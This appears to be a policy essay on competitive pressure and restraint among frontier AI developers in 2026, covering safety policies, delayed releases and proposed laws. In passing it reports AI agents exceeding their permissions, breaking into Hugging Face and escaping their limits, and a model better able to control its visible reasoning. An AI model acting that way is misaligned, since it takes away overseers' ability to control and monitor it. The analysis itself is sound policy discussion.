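Suppose someone detects an early release with probability *p* and imposes a fine *F*. Releasing early then costs *pF* on average, and if *pF* exceeds 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does. The fine must therefore exceed 5 if the chance of detection is 20%, and 50 if it is 2%.

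The 1 stands for the extra profit from releasing early. Even if detection is certain, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation can outweigh that profit only if the profit is less than $1 million. A leading developer could hope to earn far more from a few weeks' lead.

A reward for holding back would work the same way as a fine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and rivals then copy those practices. If restraint brought a company extra talent and customers worth more than 1, it would hold back without a fine. Amodei's evidence is his own hiring experience, so it is hard to tell how large the reward is.

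Companies also play this game repeatedly. Suppose each would respond to a rival's early release by releasing early in every later round. A company that breaks from waiting gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, while one that keeps waiting gets 3 every time. Waiting is better if the company values each round more than half as much as the one before it. But the threat of retaliation works only if companies can see when a rival has released early.

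*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) gives a fuller theory. In its model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increases with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It can also increase when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skip precautions. Evidence that a rival is keeping to its safeguards may therefore ease the pressure to skip them, while evidence of how fast the rival is progressing may add to it.

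### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

The pledge always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace its growth in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, contained a much broader adjustment clause, which let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

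Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, if it stopped while less careful companies continued, they could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Second, the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

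Before the rewrite, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to require protection against the theft of model weights by a hostile state for its own more advanced models, but now recommends it to the whole industry instead.

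Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost was comparable. It began publishing regular Risk Reports and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

Critics considered this a poor exchange. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had anticipated such complaints in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that readers could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

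Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, then came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have shown governments and the public that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They thought there would be much less alarm over a report that the risk was too high but that releasing the model was still justified.

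Anthropic's argument about incentives is stronger than its critics acknowledge, because any threshold that triggers a burdensome requirement gives a company a reason to decide that its models haven't crossed it. But Anthropic could have kept the pause and addressed this problem by letting an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The clarification did not commit Anthropic to pausing, but the company did pause before the end of the year.

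### Other companies' adjustment clauses

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these terms may change.

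Google DeepMind took a looser position, writing in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These clauses make a company's promise to hold back more credible, though they can also serve as loopholes. The company can keep its promise without losing to a careless rival, and the threat to respond may discourage that rival from releasing early. OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment is particularly useful because it lets outsiders dispute the reason.

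Under such a clause, the most careless company can set the standard for everyone. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without proper safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so, allowing the developer to use its clause, is 41%. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits the damage only if the rival has some safeguards.

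The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them citing competitors. One of the index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but seven outside experts did the grading.

### The Seoul commitments

The promises from the 2024 Seoul summit came closest to a common standard. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

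In December 2025, well after the Paris deadline, METR found that twelve of the twenty companies had published policies. Nine policies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty companies had published both kinds of conditions, and nine had published neither.

Drawing on evidence up to June 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu AI, to publish a full framework. It also found that xAI, another signatory, had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to deployment decisions. Without such a procedure, a company can publish a policy that doesn't limit what it releases.

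It is harder to tell whether the companies that published policies followed them. METR's count covers what companies wrote, not whether any reached a threshold and stopped. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, because the company no longer commits to pausing when it can't keep risks acceptable. But the Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, so an outsider would struggle to prove a violation.

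Law may have had more effect than the summit. The Future of Life Institute links five developers' recent, fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

### Two models that companies held back

The strongest evidence that companies don't always yield to competitive pressure is that they have kept finished models off the market. Anthropic used Claude Mythos internally for 15 weeks, from February to June, before it released a version with safeguards to the public. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting, as quoted in the newsletter Tech Trenches.

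The dates support the claim that Anthropic waited, but not its estimate of the cost. Any developer needs time to test a model and prepare to serve it to the public, so restraint accounts for only part of the 15 weeks. Anthropic also hadn't published a threshold that required it to wait. It announced its condition for wider access in April, after internal use had begun.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things it had no permission to do.

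This is a better example than Mythos of a test affecting a release, because OpenAI had a launch planned and the results apparently stopped it. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark for staying within scope, so outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed or what would have been good enough. The company was also under unusual pressure, and might otherwise have released the same model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another had escaped its limits eight days before the report.

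The cost of shelving the model is uncertain too. OpenAI could continue to sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought. It also kept working on successors, and by the end of November it had rated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Anthropic's November delay

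On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest part of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the releases will wait until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Smaller research projects would continue in the meantime.

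Anthropic used the time to move dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, with plans to move well over 100. It also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer the company is, because the issues may range from trivial to serious.

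Six weeks is a substantial delay if the company's lead is small. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. He also put the US lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

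Anthropic kept releasing models while it prepared to slow down. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. On 19 November it went public and raised $81 billion, the largest listing on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scripps News reports that the company was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

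It is consistent to sell current models while delaying the next one, since the next one may be much more dangerous. But with current models still on sale, the delay cost Anthropic little revenue in the weeks around its listing. Most of the cost would come in 2027, if rivals have a better model by then.

Rivals did not obviously slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. Google claims that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google was already developing these models when Anthropic announced its delay, so their release doesn't show how Google will respond to it.

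### What a 14-day wait does

Anthropic also adopted a rule for internal deployment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Work on safety, alignment and security is exempt. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Making each new model wait before it helps build the next is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, which then build better ones still. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

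At present the shorter wait would make little difference. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would mean losing about 12% of the time in which that model could help with research, and older models could do some of the work instead. The wait would matter much more if models could build their successors within days, because it would lengthen a 10-day cycle to 24 days.

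The rule also requires someone to decide which models advance the frontier, because a company could otherwise avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Someone also has to separate safety research from capabilities research, though some work, such as a tool that finds errors in training code, could help with both.

### What outsiders could confirm

| Restraint in 2026 | Condition published beforehand? | What it stopped | Cost to the company | What outsiders can confirm |
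|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos held back, February to June | No, Anthropic gave one in April | General release | Part of a lead of several months, according to Amodei | The dates, but not the size of the lost lead |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | No pass mark known | A release planned for October | Unknown | Little beyond press reports |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | A large training run | At least six weeks | That it also told investors about a delay |
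| Anthropic's pause in general releases | No | Some newer models | "Costly", according to Amodei | Whether a new frontier model appears |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes | Too early to tell | Probably small for now | Nothing yet, though an evaluator could check |

Only the 14-day wait is a numerical rule that Anthropic published before having to apply it. The other four decisions may have been sensible, but the companies made them case by case and could have decided differently without breaking a published rule.

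Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. A company could announce that it was postponing a date it had never planned to meet. It could also call an ordinary engineering delay a safety measure.

Tech Trenches also reports evidence that partly answers its own criticism of Anthropic. It says the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The filing came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic did not invent the delay for the essay. The filing doesn't show when training would otherwise have begun, or whether six weeks was enough.

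The stock market provides little further evidence of whether investors regarded the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but investors had already learned of the delay from the filing, before the shares went on sale. MSCI, a stock index company, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

The six METR researchers with employee-level access could compare the old training schedule with the new one, and examine computing records to see whether a new model worked on capabilities research during its 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay doesn't commit anyone to check this or to publish a log.

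Each developer could make a simple improvement by giving its evaluator a training schedule every quarter. The evaluator could then confirm that a delay was real, how long it lasted and what caused it, without revealing the schedule to competitors.

### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had already called in June for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

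His September essay relied more on cooperation. It proposed outside evaluators in every leading company, shared limits on how fast companies in democratic countries advance, and coordination with China. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express quotes his warning that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. For instance, rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law.

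The November essay sets out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. As Diario TI summarises them:

1. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
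3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. The agency would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

These principles would change developers' incentives. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to catch a company that breaks the rules. The power to block a model would remove the reward for releasing it early, which is more reliable than setting a fine large enough to outweigh that reward. Because the same rules would apply to every frontier company in the country, a careful company could wait without falling behind its American rivals.

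The fifth principle is the closest to a staged release, but Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. Leaving the values to an agency is reasonable, because the right ones will change as models and tests change. Until the agency publishes them, though, nobody can say whether the law would have stopped any existing model.

Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. thezvi supports both positions but doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

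### OpenAI's response

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

They also describe the problem in the two-company game from a developer's point of view. They write that OpenAI paused training in September at "a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that can't see what its rivals are doing can't reward their restraint or respond when they abandon it.

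OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

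Perplexity has an advantage over many benchmarks because it changes smoothly and doesn't saturate the way they do once a model answers every question correctly. But companies can compare scores only if they use the same text, split it into tokens in a comparable way and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also misses some of what makes a model dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long hacking tasks without making it better at predicting text.

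OpenAI would base the first threshold on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. This would be a meaningful test for OpenAI, because the company reported in its system card that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had raised the idea eight days earlier in an essay calling for shared measures of both progress and monitoring, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

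The proposal doesn't yet have a numerical threshold, a timetable or an enforcer. Diario TI notes that it relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role. As it stands, it might help companies detect early releases but would not penalise them. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step toward a common measure, so the two proposals could be combined by making OpenAI's measure one of the tests behind a legal threshold.

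### The case against binding rules

Some opponents think Amodei's rules would give the government and the largest companies too much power. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks has accused him of wanting a DMV for AI. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects established companies with many lawyers to write the rules and keep others out.

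According to Fortune, Amodei has said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. These exemptions protect small start-ups but not a company about to reach the frontier, which would face the same evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic with much less money to pay for them. Public funding for the tests would reduce this problem, and publishing thresholds in advance would leave officials less room to favour some companies.

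Another objection is that waiting periods would help China catch up. If all progress stopped during a single 90-day wait, a lead of six to twelve months would shrink by a quarter to a half. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but the waits would recur with each new generation. Amodei would pair the rules with tighter controls on advanced chips and on China's remote access to data centres. Whether that is enough depends on how well the controls work.

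Other opponents think the rules are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until there are federal regulations. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thinks AI progress could accelerate dramatically even with the proposed waiting periods. A 60-day wait would still permit six generations of self-improvement a year, which gives his view some support. According to Business Today, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also want their companies to stop training new models.

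In another criticism reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a future model will be, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous ones an official "stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to any threshold that relies on tests. A rule that blocks a model until its developer has ruled out the danger would partly answer it, but only if regulators were willing to refuse approval when the evidence was unclear.

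A ban would also need enforcement. Anthropic argued in June, in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Anthropic was explaining why it would not pause alone, but a government trying to enforce a permanent ban would face the same difficulty, especially abroad.

The most specific criticism concerns Anthropic's lobbying. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. As Tech Trenches describes it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic soon said it would change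 the language on state law, and Amodei's essay takes the opposite position to the draft on that point.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the policy group LawAI, called Amodei's essay "very good" but predicted that Anthropic would continue to oppose strong laws in practice. To test this, he proposed that someone write the federal bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic state publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing such a law one of his top priorities, but according to Tech Trenches, his essay gives no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.
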